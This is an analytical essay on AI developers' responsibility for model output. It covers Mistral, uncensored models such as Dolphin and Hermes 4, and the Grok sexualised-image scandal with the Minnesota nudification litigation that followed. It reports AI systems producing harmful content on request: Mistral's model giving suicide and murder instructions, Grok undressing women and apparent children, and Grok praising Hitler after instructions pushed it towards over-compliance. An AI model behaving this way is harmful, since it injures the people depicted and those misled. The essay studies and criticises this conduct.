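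Critics found that Mistral's model would answer requests its competitors refused. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* drew on the outlet's own tests and on 178 questions and answers compiled by the safety researcher Paul Röttger. The model discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and gave instructions for suicide and murder. Röttger objected mainly to the lack of disclosure. Mistral had published no safety evaluation, and he thought it should have said from the start if it meant to share an unmoderated model. After he posted his results, Mistral added a notice that the model had no moderation mechanism.

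Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder, answered the critics in early October. "It was not a mistake," he told Sifted in *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He described the company's models "almost as a programming language", which people can also use to write malware. He argued that the safest design was a model that could answer anything, with the maker of each application telling it what not to answer. He held application makers responsible for safe distribution, but accepted that companies like his should supply the tools for building guardrails.

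Mensch's position is more careful than Hartford's because he assigns responsibility for safety to someone. It also fits what Mistral did next. In November 2024 the company released a moderation tool that sorts text into nine categories, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) disclosed that the company's chatbot, Le Chat, used the same tool. Mistral still publishes open weights, and VentureBeat reported that the Mistral 3 family of December 2025 came with a licence allowing unrestricted commercial use. The company has taken back some of the responsibility on one subject, however, by committing to release generative models only after training and evaluating them for child safety.

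Mistral left limits to whoever built the application, but an application maker may decide to add none. The chatbot service Venice chose to leave limits to the user. In June 2025, Venice and the Dolphin project, which grew out of Hartford's work, produced an uncensored model from one of Mistral's, and it became the default uncensored model on Venice, according to Featherless' *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* (2025).

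### Uncensored models since 2025

Hartford has kept to his position. The Dolphin 3.0 model card calls the model "your tool, an extension of your will" and tells users that they are the "creator and originator" of whatever they generate with it. Much of the card is aimed at businesses and promises them control over their data, their instructions to the model and the model's values. In his 2023 essay, Hartford accepted that popular chatbots on public websites should resist dangerous questions, but his claim was about models that people run for themselves.

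Venice gives up that distinction by offering an uncensored model as a consumer app. Axios (2024) reported at the launch that the app neither stored questions nor censored answers. In an April 2025 interview for the BitCourier website, Chris (2025) asked Venice's founder, Erik Voorhees, who comes from the cryptocurrency business, how he dealt with worries about harmful content. Voorhees replied that he did not care to address people concerned about safety "at the expense of free speech", and added, "The mere creation of content is not harmful." He said bad actors might do something harmful with the content later, which places the wrong in that later act.

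Nous Research, a US start-up, made a similar case in August 2025 for Hermes 4, a family of open models it advertised as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". The company supported this with its own test, described in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The test used 166 prompts covering 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse, and models earned points for answering. The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 when it reasoned before replying, compared with 17.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

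However, Teknium and colleagues reversed the scoring in three of the 32 categories, giving points for refusing requests that involved harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, or suicide and self-harm. The total does not show how often Hermes 4 refused these requests. Still, the scoring shows that a company opposed to censorship thought some refusals were correct, including on the subject where Glimpse AI had cited concerns about censorship.

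### What a developer can still change after release

The developer of a hosted chatbot can patch it at any time, so refusing to is a continuing choice. Glimpse AI could have added a crisis message for everyone on Nomi on any day after Al Nowatzki's ticket. The developer of an open-weight model can change the next version, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a report from Black Forest Labs, another developer of open image models, concedes that a developer cannot fully withdraw all copies if someone discovers a vulnerability after release. This was especially clear with Mistral's first model, which the company released as a torrent, a file that users pass directly to one another. The file stays available as long as one of them keeps sharing it.

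A developer can do little about old copies of a model, as Stability AI's later rules show. The company can punish a breach by cutting off access to its products and services, but this hardly matters to someone who runs the model at home and never uses those services. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai, a site where people share and run image models, removed Stability AI's core models from its image generator to comply with the new policy. The policy did not cover two older and widely used versions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which remained fully usable.

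A developer cannot change copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so it would be unfair to accuse it of refusing to fix them. It still controls its hosted service, its documentation, the moderation tools it supplies and, most importantly, the next release. Black Forest Labs also watches for misuse after release and asks websites to take down abusive versions. If a developer learns of a harmful output and then publishes a new model with the same fault, that does count as refusing to intervene. Before a first release there may be no complaints to answer, but the developer has reason to look for mistakes then because it knows it won't be able to correct them afterwards.

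### How far the comparison with tools holds

The comparison is right that someone who generates a fake image to blackmail a colleague is to blame for it, whatever software they used. But the user's guilt does not by itself clear the developer. Product liability law recognises that a driver can be at fault in a crash while the carmaker is also at fault for defective brakes. The developers' argument works only if a user's misuse leaves the maker with no responsibility at all.

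That claim is hard to defend when the maker could foresee the misuse. The Verge's *Anyone can use this AI art generator — that's the risk* quoted Mostaque in 2022 saying that his company had already "seen people create amazingly hateful things". His estimate of users' good intentions does little to help him, because if 1 percent of a million users mean harm, that is 10,000 people. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued in 2022 that OpenAI's and Stability AI's efforts to prevent misuse had "foreseeably failed" and that both companies shared responsibility for the harm. They included OpenAI, even though it had kept its own generator closed, because its published work had led others to build copies.

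Knife makers also foresee stabbings, so foreseeability alone cannot settle the matter. A kitchen knife that could not cut flesh would be useless, and nobody knows how to make one that cuts only food. Mensch's comparison to a programming language is similar, since a language that could not express malware could hardly express ordinary software. But a person who misuses a programming language has to know how to write the malware. A model supplies much of that skill, and its developer can weaken some abilities while leaving most others intact.

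Black Forest Labs provides the best evidence that this is possible. It removed several kinds of nude and pornographic material from its training data, then retrained its FLUX.2 image models to resist producing child abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images of real people. An outside firm, Cinder, tested the models with nearly 4,000 prompts. The retraining cut the number of successful attempts by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions, and the finished models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open models. The company calls itself a small team and ranks its models among the most capable of their kind, so it seems that a small developer can take these precautions and still build a competitive model. However, the company was reporting on its own product, and the tests did not measure how well the protection holds up after someone deliberately alters the model.

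Despite that last limitation, precautions are worth having even if they fail against experts, because many people who would misuse a model have neither the skill nor the patience to alter one. The usual objection, that a determined person will get round precautions and so they only inconvenience the honest, is therefore weak. Mostaque's remark that the chaos was coming anyway is weak too. It may be true that a rival would soon have released something comparable, but every developer can say the same, and if that excuse is accepted, nobody is responsible for the outcome.

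Some precautions limit legitimate uses of a model more than others. Removing nudity from training data hinders artists doing legitimate work as well as abusers. Testing a model and publishing the results, as Röttger wanted Mistral to do, doesn't restrict what users can do with it. Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its launch, so it could presumably have paid for this.

It is harder to say whether testing should be compulsory. In 2026 most of the large technology companies backed an open letter against banning open-weight models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, replied that it had never sought a ban but that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" should undergo mandatory safety testing. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, called this a ban in effect. Whether it would be one depends largely on the test. If a model had to remain safe after any alteration,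 perhaps no open model could pass. But a developer can test the version it publishes and still release it, as Black Forest Labs has shown.

The comparison with tools is weakest when the harm falls on someone who never used the model. Hartford's argument that the computer is his own works well for an erotic story or a violent novel, where the person who asked for the text takes the risk. It doesn't justify the harm to a woman whose photograph a stranger has put through a nudification tool, which makes a realistic image of a real person undressed, usually without consent. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*, a review of the image generator, raises the same problem with child abuse imagery.

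Voorhees's claim that creating content harms nobody also fails for sexual images of identifiable people. The claim is plausible for most text, because a reader still has to act on the text before it harms anyone. But a sexual image can wrong the person it depicts as soon as someone makes it, and sharing it is enough to humiliate her. xAI, the developer of Grok, has likewise said that users are responsible for what they make, but it runs Grok on its own servers and can stop such images for everyone at once. The developer of a downloadable model can't patch the copies people already have, so its best chance to protect her is before release.

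## Musk's claim that critics of Grok wanted censorship

The argument about censorship reached governments in January 2026, over xAI's chatbot Grok. Elon Musk controls xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, where users can ask it questions under a post and everyone can see the replies. In late December 2025, X began letting users edit photographs in the same way. Many users asked Grok to undress women, and some asked it to undress children.

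### From the launch to the block of 14 January

X introduced the editing feature on 29 December, according to The Independent. Users needed only a photograph of someone and a short instruction. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it.

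Grok posted the results publicly, where the woman pictured and everyone who knew her could see them. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a sexualised picture of herself. Indicator reported that Grok added a bikini to an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, says it first contacted X on 5 January. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that by 6 January X faced a backlash from governments around the world.

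On 8 January (9 January in Britain), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. But subscribers could still digitally undress people in images, Futurism noted, and the web version of Grok continued to generate graphic sexual images for free.

Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, then pointed out that the law allowed blocking X in Britain altogether. Around 10 January, Musk answered that ministers "want any excuse for censorship". He also called the British government "fascist", according to Nolan (2026) in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*.

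X announced a second restriction on 14 January, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes its two parts. When editing an existing photograph, Grok's account will no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user, paying or not, in any country. When Grok generates a new picture of a real person from a written description, X blocks bikinis and similar clothing only in places where such images are illegal.

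Afterwards, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Grok app and website still made sexual images in private. xAI had therefore partly fixed the output in two steps, and Musk complained about censorship between the two.

### The defence at its strongest

Musk's defence has to be pieced together from short posts. He said that other chatbots and editing programs could do the same thing as Grok, and that Britain was singling out his platform. He had some evidence for the first point. Apps that undress women in photographs have existed since around 2019, and the week before X's feature appeared, WIRED reported that people were getting Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to put women into bikinis.

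On the second point, he could cite a long quarrel between X and European regulators. In December 2025, the European Commission had fined X €120 million over matters unrelated to Grok, including its blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department now supports X's attempt to have that fine annulled. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had said that European online safety laws suppress political speech. Someone who agreed with Vance could reasonably suspect that officials had been looking for a complaint against X that nobody would want to dispute, and had found one in Grok.

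X also had rules against abuse. A spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", TechSpot reported. On this view, the police and the platform should pursue the abuser and leave the tool unchanged for everyone else. Many of the pictures, including Musk's picture of himself, were also lawful in many countries because they showed only an adult in a bikini.

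The threat to block X gave Musk his strongest argument. Kendall promised Ofcom the government's full support if it chose to use that power. Nolan wrote that Malaysia and Indonesia had already blocked X temporarily, although *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes Indonesia's block as covering Grok alone. Blocking X would cut off millions of people who follow the news and argue about politics there and have never asked Grok to undress anyone. If changing one feature would be enough, a block would also fail a test of proportionality, which requires that a restriction go no further than its purpose needs. Musk's complaint was at least about a government, which can silence people, whereas Glimpse AI had complained of censorship to a customer.

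### How many images Grok made

The most quoted figure, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from *Grok Floods X with Sexualized Images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches and campaigns against online hate, published the report on 22 January 2026. CCDH used AI software to sort a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted between 29 December and 8 January. It counted only images that Grok had posted publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

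The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reprints the results. CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to an estimated 3,002,712. It judged that 101 were likely to show children, which scales up to 23,338. Over eleven days, these totals work out to about 190 sexualised images a minute, as widely reported, and one image of an apparent child every 41 seconds, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports.

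With a sample this large, sampling error changes the total of 3 million by only about 1%. The figure for children is less exact because it rests on 101 images, and sampling error would put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition matters far more than the sampling. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. The total may therefore include images of people who asked for a bikini picture of themselves, as Musk did, or who were already wearing swimwear in the original, so it should not be cited as a count of illegal or non-consensual images. But it also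 leaves out everything that users made privately in the Grok app or on the website.

Musk might also object to CCDH as a source. He sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for the New York Times. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million in nine days, were sexual images of women. They counted only women and called the estimate conservative.

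Bloomberg's figure was about 6,700 images an hour, well below the 11,400 an hour that CCDH's total implies. It came from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed a single 24-hour period. Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, a larger share than CCDH did, so a stricter definition is unlikely to explain her lower figure. If that share comes from the same 24 hours, she looked at roughly 7,900 images an hour of every kind, whereas CCDH's total for all images works out at about 17,500 an hour. Most of the gap therefore comes from the number of images each counted. Either Oh chose a quieter day than average or she captured only part of Grok's output.

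### Rival tools and the complaint of being singled out

The scale of Grok's output counts against Musk's claim that others were doing the same. Conger and colleagues compared Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough, because a pornographic video is worse than a bikini picture and takes more work to make. Still, visitors to the forum had gone looking for such material, whereas on X a user typed a reply under a stranger's photograph, and Grok made the picture and published it.

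Rivals' products also behaved differently in tests. In mid- and late January 2026, after X had announced both restrictions, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another. Grok often produced sexualised images, even when they told it that the person had not consented. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) repeated this finding in October. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused near-identical prompts. WIRED's report shows that rivals' limits had partly failed in December, so Musk was partly right about what those tools could do. But rivals should repair those limits, and their failures do nothing to help the women whom Grok undressed.

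The evidence for the complaint about unequal treatment is also weak. Ofcom had fined the operator of a nudification site in November 2025 for failing to check users' ages. Britain's planned ban on supplying such tools, which Kendall announced on 12 January, applies to companies in general. Even Vance agreed that the images were "entirely unacceptable", according to the British minister David Lammy, who raised the matter with him in Washington.

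Britain's Online Safety Act treats AI images that users share with one another like any other post. But it does not cover chatbots that interact with only one user, do not search the web and cannot produce pornography, Katten explains. In February, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside the scope of its investigation into X, according to Digital Policy Alert. A private app that made the same bikini pictures could therefore face fewer rules than X. Publishing a picture to an audience does most of the damage to the person in it, which is a reason for the difference, but Musk could fairly say that the law has a gap.

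Some critics thought the focus on Grok was too narrow. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh argued that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X extended well beyond Grok. He quoted a post that invited users to see a neighbour without clothes, and complained that X had blocked the group's research. If he is right, regulators had more to examine on X than Musk acknowledged in his defence.

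### Banning and punishing abusive users

xAI can show that it has punished people. By July 2026, its rules expressly forbade "undressing or nudifying real persons". It told a court that month that it had suspended 52,222 accounts during the year and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that receives reports of child abuse images. It said that these had led to at least 244 arrests. Those are serious numbers, although US law requires companies to report such material when they find it. The reports also do nothing for an adult whom a stranger has undressed.

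Grok itself carried out the forbidden requests, so punishment came only after the image existed and X had published it, which was too late for the people pictured. Of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29% were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could open it.

The fourth plaintiff in a lawsuit against xAI, a young woman from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph taken when she was 11. She says he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. She also alleges that xAI reported only the original photograph and did not respond when the police asked for the images Grok had made. If she proves this, xAI's enforcement figures will look much less impressive.

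xAI's own suit, in July 2026, took the idea of user responsibility as far as it can go. The company sued Terry Harwood, a Grok user, over sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. Its terms of service include an indemnity clause, under which a user promises to cover the company's losses. xAI argued that this clause obliged Harwood to pay for the lawsuits that his victims had brought against xAI.

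If xAI wins, the suit may discourage some abusers, but it would not make Grok safer. An indemnity only determines who pays after the harm is done, and few individuals could cover a large judgment. In Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), Mike Masnick thought it strange for xAI to sue a customer for a use that its own tool had allowed. He recalled that Musk had asked Grok to put his head on a bikini picture during the craze and had called it "perfect". That picture humiliated nobody, but it publicized what Grok would do to other people's photographs.

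In the filing, xAI wrote that Grok may be "open and truth-seeking" but offers no safe harbour for illegal, harmful or abusive conduct. That is close to what the critics Musk accused of wanting censorship had said in January. xAI evidently believes that a chatbot can refuse to undress real people and remain open. It has since gone to court against a Minnesota law that would make this refusal compulsory, but it objects to the legal requirement rather than the fix itself.

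### The British and European cases

The threat to block X was more remote than Musk made it sound. Kendall had spoken of services that "refuse to comply with U.K. law". Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), opened on 12 January, explains that Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. To block a site, Ofcom has to ask a court, in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, and the court may agree only if a block is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm in Britain.

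*X under formal UK probe over Grok's sexualized images* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Ofcom signalled caution about blocking X on the day it opened the case. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new restrictions "a welcome development" while continuing to investigate what had gone wrong. Musk was right that blocking a whole platform over one feature would be a grave step, but a company can object to a block while switching the feature off. X's restriction of 14 January also made a block much harder to justify.

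In February and March 2026, Ofcom researchers tested X and Grok with accounts of their own. On 14 October, the regulator narrowed the case. It had found that users who had not proved their age could access some age-restricted pornography on X. This fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had corrected it immediately. Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, without making any finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content. The case still covers intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom has not issued even a provisional finding against X, and it aims to publish another update before the end of the year.

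The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a report on them beforehand, as the law requires for such a change (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

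X's own documents may weaken Musk's claim. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She overstates the evidence when she describes all 23,000 images in CCDH's estimate as child sexual abuse material, because CCDH counted sexualised images, which may not all qualify. The Commission had not decided the case when she wrote on 3 December.

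Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned any AI system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may sell an image generator in the EU only if it has adequate technical safeguards against such output. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Those requests make it even harder to argue that European regulators care only about X.

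However, the ban may not cover most of what Grok did in January. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, for adults, the ban covers images that show an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or show that person in sexually explicit activity. A picture of a woman in a bikini may show neither. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so the boundary is not yet settled. X's own rule for Grok's account, which forbids putting real people into revealing clothing, may therefore be stricter than the law European legislators passed after the scandal. Nine of the ten most popular specialist sites were also still accessible in the EU on 3 December, the day after the ban began, according to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

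### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI had moved much faster six months before the image episode. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. The same day, xAI said that it was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It stopped Grok's text replies for a time. It also deleted a line from Grok's instructions that had told the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

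On 12 July, xAI apologised and said an update had brought back old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. In the image episode, the block on putting real people into revealing clothing came 16 days after the editing feature launched.

xAI also explained the two failures differently. In July, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which put the fault in the product. In January, Grok was again doing what users told it to do, but X began by warning the users. Nor did Musk call the July correction censorship, although it restricted more lawful expression. The First Amendment protects most hate speech from the US government, whereas it does not protect child sexual abuse material at all.

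The July fault was easier to fix because engineers could reverse a recent change. Image editing was a new feature with many harmless uses, and a filter that can tell a holiday snapshot from a degrading picture is harder to build. That may explain why a lasting fix took until 14 January, but not why xAI let Grok keep editing people's photographs in the meantime, when in July it had stopped Grok's text replies within a day.

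## The constitutional case against compulsory safeguards

In July 2026, xAI sued Minnesota over a law that fines companies whose tools undress real people. Free-speech law applies much better to this complaint than to Glimpse AI's reply to a customer, because here a government was deciding which pictures a model may produce.

### How the First Amendment limits laws about output

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of what the speech says or shows. A ban on using loudspeakers to criticise the mayor is content-based, but a ban on using them after ten at night is content-neutral. A content-based law usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Content-neutral laws face a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must serve a substantial interest and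 not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium appears. If model output is speech, a law forbidding chatbots to write violent fiction would meet the same objection.

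States may ban a few kinds of content outright, including obscenity and sexual images of real children, so lawsuits often depend on what else a law covers. The overbreadth doctrine lets a court strike down a whole law if too many of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show children in sexual situations, because the ban also covered invented characters and adult actors who looked young. Nudification is much closer to the altered photographs of real children covered by a separate provision, which nobody had challenged, and the Court remarked that those pictures affect the interests of the children in them.

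A further problem is strict liability, which makes a company liable for a forbidden result even if it did not know of the result and took care to prevent it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books they had not read. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a bookseller under such a rule would sell only what he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well. An AI developer cannot have a person inspect millions of outputs, so under strict liability it would have an even stronger incentive to block any output that might be forbidden.

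These doctrines guard against the real danger that governments will dictate what AI models say. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". An American legislature free to regulate model output could write its own rules about what a chatbot may say on abortion, race or elections.

### What HF 1606 bans

Minnesota's law, House File 1606, followed testimony from three women whose pictures the same man had turned into pornography. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, told legislators that he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and targeted more than 80 other women. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, recounts the hearing and sets out the law's text.

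The law prohibits websites, apps and other services from letting users "nudify" an image or video. To nudify is to alter the image or video so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person. "Intimate part" means the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast. The law exempts services that depend on the user's technical or artistic skill, such as ordinary photo-editing software.

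The penalty falls on the company, not individual users, as the state explained in *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). It can reach $500,000 per violation, and the people depicted can sue for damages. The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026, to take effect on 1 August.

### xAI's objections and Minnesota's answers

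xAI called the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression", according to Carmenaty (2026), in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*. It did not defend nudification. It conceded that Minnesota may legitimately prohibit people from spreading fake nude images of real people without their consent, and it told the court that it already bans users who make them. The dispute is over what else the law catches and who has to pay.

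Minnesota's main answer was that the law regulates what a tool can do, not speech, and that selling such a tool is no more expressive than selling lock picks to someone who wants to break into a bookshop. The comparison comes from a federal appeals court's ruling on copyright, and it fits this law poorly. A lock pick opens a door whatever the books inside say, but nobody can tell whether Grok has broken Minnesota's law without looking at what the picture shows, so xAI probably has the stronger argument on this point.

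Minnesota could still win the case if it lost that point. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's revenge porn law under strict scrutiny. The attorney general's brief cites that ruling as if it had placed such images outside the First Amendment, but the court upheld the law even though it restricted protected speech. The law passed strict scrutiny partly because it covered only intentional sharing without consent and had exceptions for matters such as news and science. HF 1606 has neither limit, and most of xAI's objections concern what the law leaves out.

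#### The definition of "intimate part"

xAI complained that the list includes parts of the body that people routinely display in public, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the law would ban images that contain no nudity. The state replied that nudity was never the point. A competitive swimmer who poses in a Speedo has chosen to be seen that way, whereas someone photographed fully dressed and altered to wear one has not.

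Minnesota's ban is a good answer to what happened on X in January, when Grok edited pictures of women to show them in bikinis. It apparently covers those pictures, while the EU's new ban may not. But on the state's reading, Minnesota's law would also cover an online shop whose fitting tool takes a photograph of a customer in jeans and shows her in a swimsuit, even though she uploaded the photograph herself and wants to see the result.

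#### Consent

An exception for consent would protect the shopper, but xAI objected that the law has none. Reason put the complaint in the headline of *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026), although the law would fine the company that made the image, not the person who asked for it.

Minnesota replied that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and that a couple can take pictures of each other. The law removes only one way of producing such a picture. This argument works for a nude selfie but not for a picture nobody can take yet, such as a patient's preview of her body after reconstructive surgery.

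These uses are few, and a consent exception would be easy to abuse. The anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN gave legislators material citing a study in which fewer than half of "nudify" apps asked whether the person shown had consented. Even when an app asks, the user can lie. Minnesota could still have exempted services that verify consent with the person shown, which would have protected the shopper without helping a stranger who lies. It is uncertain whether such an exemption would be workable, but under strict scrutiny the state would have to explain why it was not.

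#### Satire

xAI also pointed out that the law makes no exception for images with political, journalistic, artistic or medical value. One of its examples was a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

The state gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. It said that someone could make the strongman in Photoshop, which implies that Grok could not. It also said that the law exempts all parody, because no reasonable person takes parody as fact. But the law's test is whether the body part looks real, and a photorealistic chest can appear in a picture that everybody understands as a joke. A court could resolve this by considering a caption or an absurd setting when it applies the realism test. The state invited something like this when it suggested that the federal court ask the Minnesota Supreme Court what "intimate part" means.

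#### Liability for every failure

xAI's objection to strict liability is more serious, because it applies even to a company that shares the state's aim. Suppose a million users ask a model for forbidden pictures and its safeguards stop 99.99% of them. A hundred pictures still get through, and if each counts as a violation, the penalties could reach $50 million. A company facing that risk might switch off photo editing for everyone in Minnesota.

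Minnesota answered that xAI could not claim ignorance, because the company's own count of suspended accounts and child-abuse reports showed how much illegal use it knew about. That record shows that xAI can detect a great deal of abuse, although detecting a picture afterwards is easier than preventing it. But it doesn't justify fining a company with good safeguards as much as one with none. The EU avoids this problem by requiring providers to have adequate technical safeguards and judging them on those precautions. Minnesota could have adopted the same rule with little loss.

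#### Existing laws

xAI argued that narrower laws already deal with the harm. Minnesota has a statute on deepfakes, and the federal Take It Down Act punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them.

The state has a much better argument here. Those laws apply only after someone has made and shared a picture, and the victim has to find it first. More than half of victims do not know who made the picture, according to testimony before the legislature. The state compared this approach to putting out buckets in a flooding room when one could stop the leak. xAI also said in its declaration that it can deactivate the relevant feature selectively, which suggests that it could comply without disabling the rest of Grok. The state infers that compliance would be a small burden, but it has not shown how precisely the feature can separate a degrading picture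 from a harmless one.

#### xAI's right to speak for its users

Minnesota tried to end the case before the court reached any of these questions. Ordinarily, a litigant must have standing, meaning a stake of its own in the dispute. The state argued that Grok's users might have free-speech rights but xAI did not. It also argued that xAI could not assert its users' rights, because xAI bans users who nudify people and has sued at least one of them, so its interests conflict with theirs.

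Under this argument, oddly, a developer that welcomed nudification could speak for its users, but one that had patched its model could not. The argument also does not account for cases where someone who asks for a picture of a shirtless politician may break Minnesota's law without breaking xAI's rule against undressing real people. The company and its users want the same thing in those cases.

### The rulings so far

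xAI sued on 27 July 2026 and asked for emergency relief two days later. In his *Order* (2026) of 31 July, the federal judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order, a short-term block pending a fuller hearing. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, he wrote, and the delay suggested "that harm is not immediate".

On 4 September, Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law during the lawsuit. To obtain one, a company generally has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, a loss that money could not later make good. Frank wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it had "genuinely feared" such harm, and that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment,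 and he called the constitutional issues "complex" (MPR News, 2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) presents the ruling as a victory for the law, but Frank decided only whether to block the law during the lawsuit.

xAI appealed the same day. Grok had already changed in Minnesota by then, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. If xAI removed only the ability to undress people, the change supports the state's claim that compliance is easy. If it removed harmless editing too, the change is an example of the overblocking that Brennan feared.

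Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal, Miller reported on 9 September in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026). xAI then went to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. The company disputed the finding of delay and said its image tool had "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The court granted the injunction on 2 October in a single sentence, without giving reasons.

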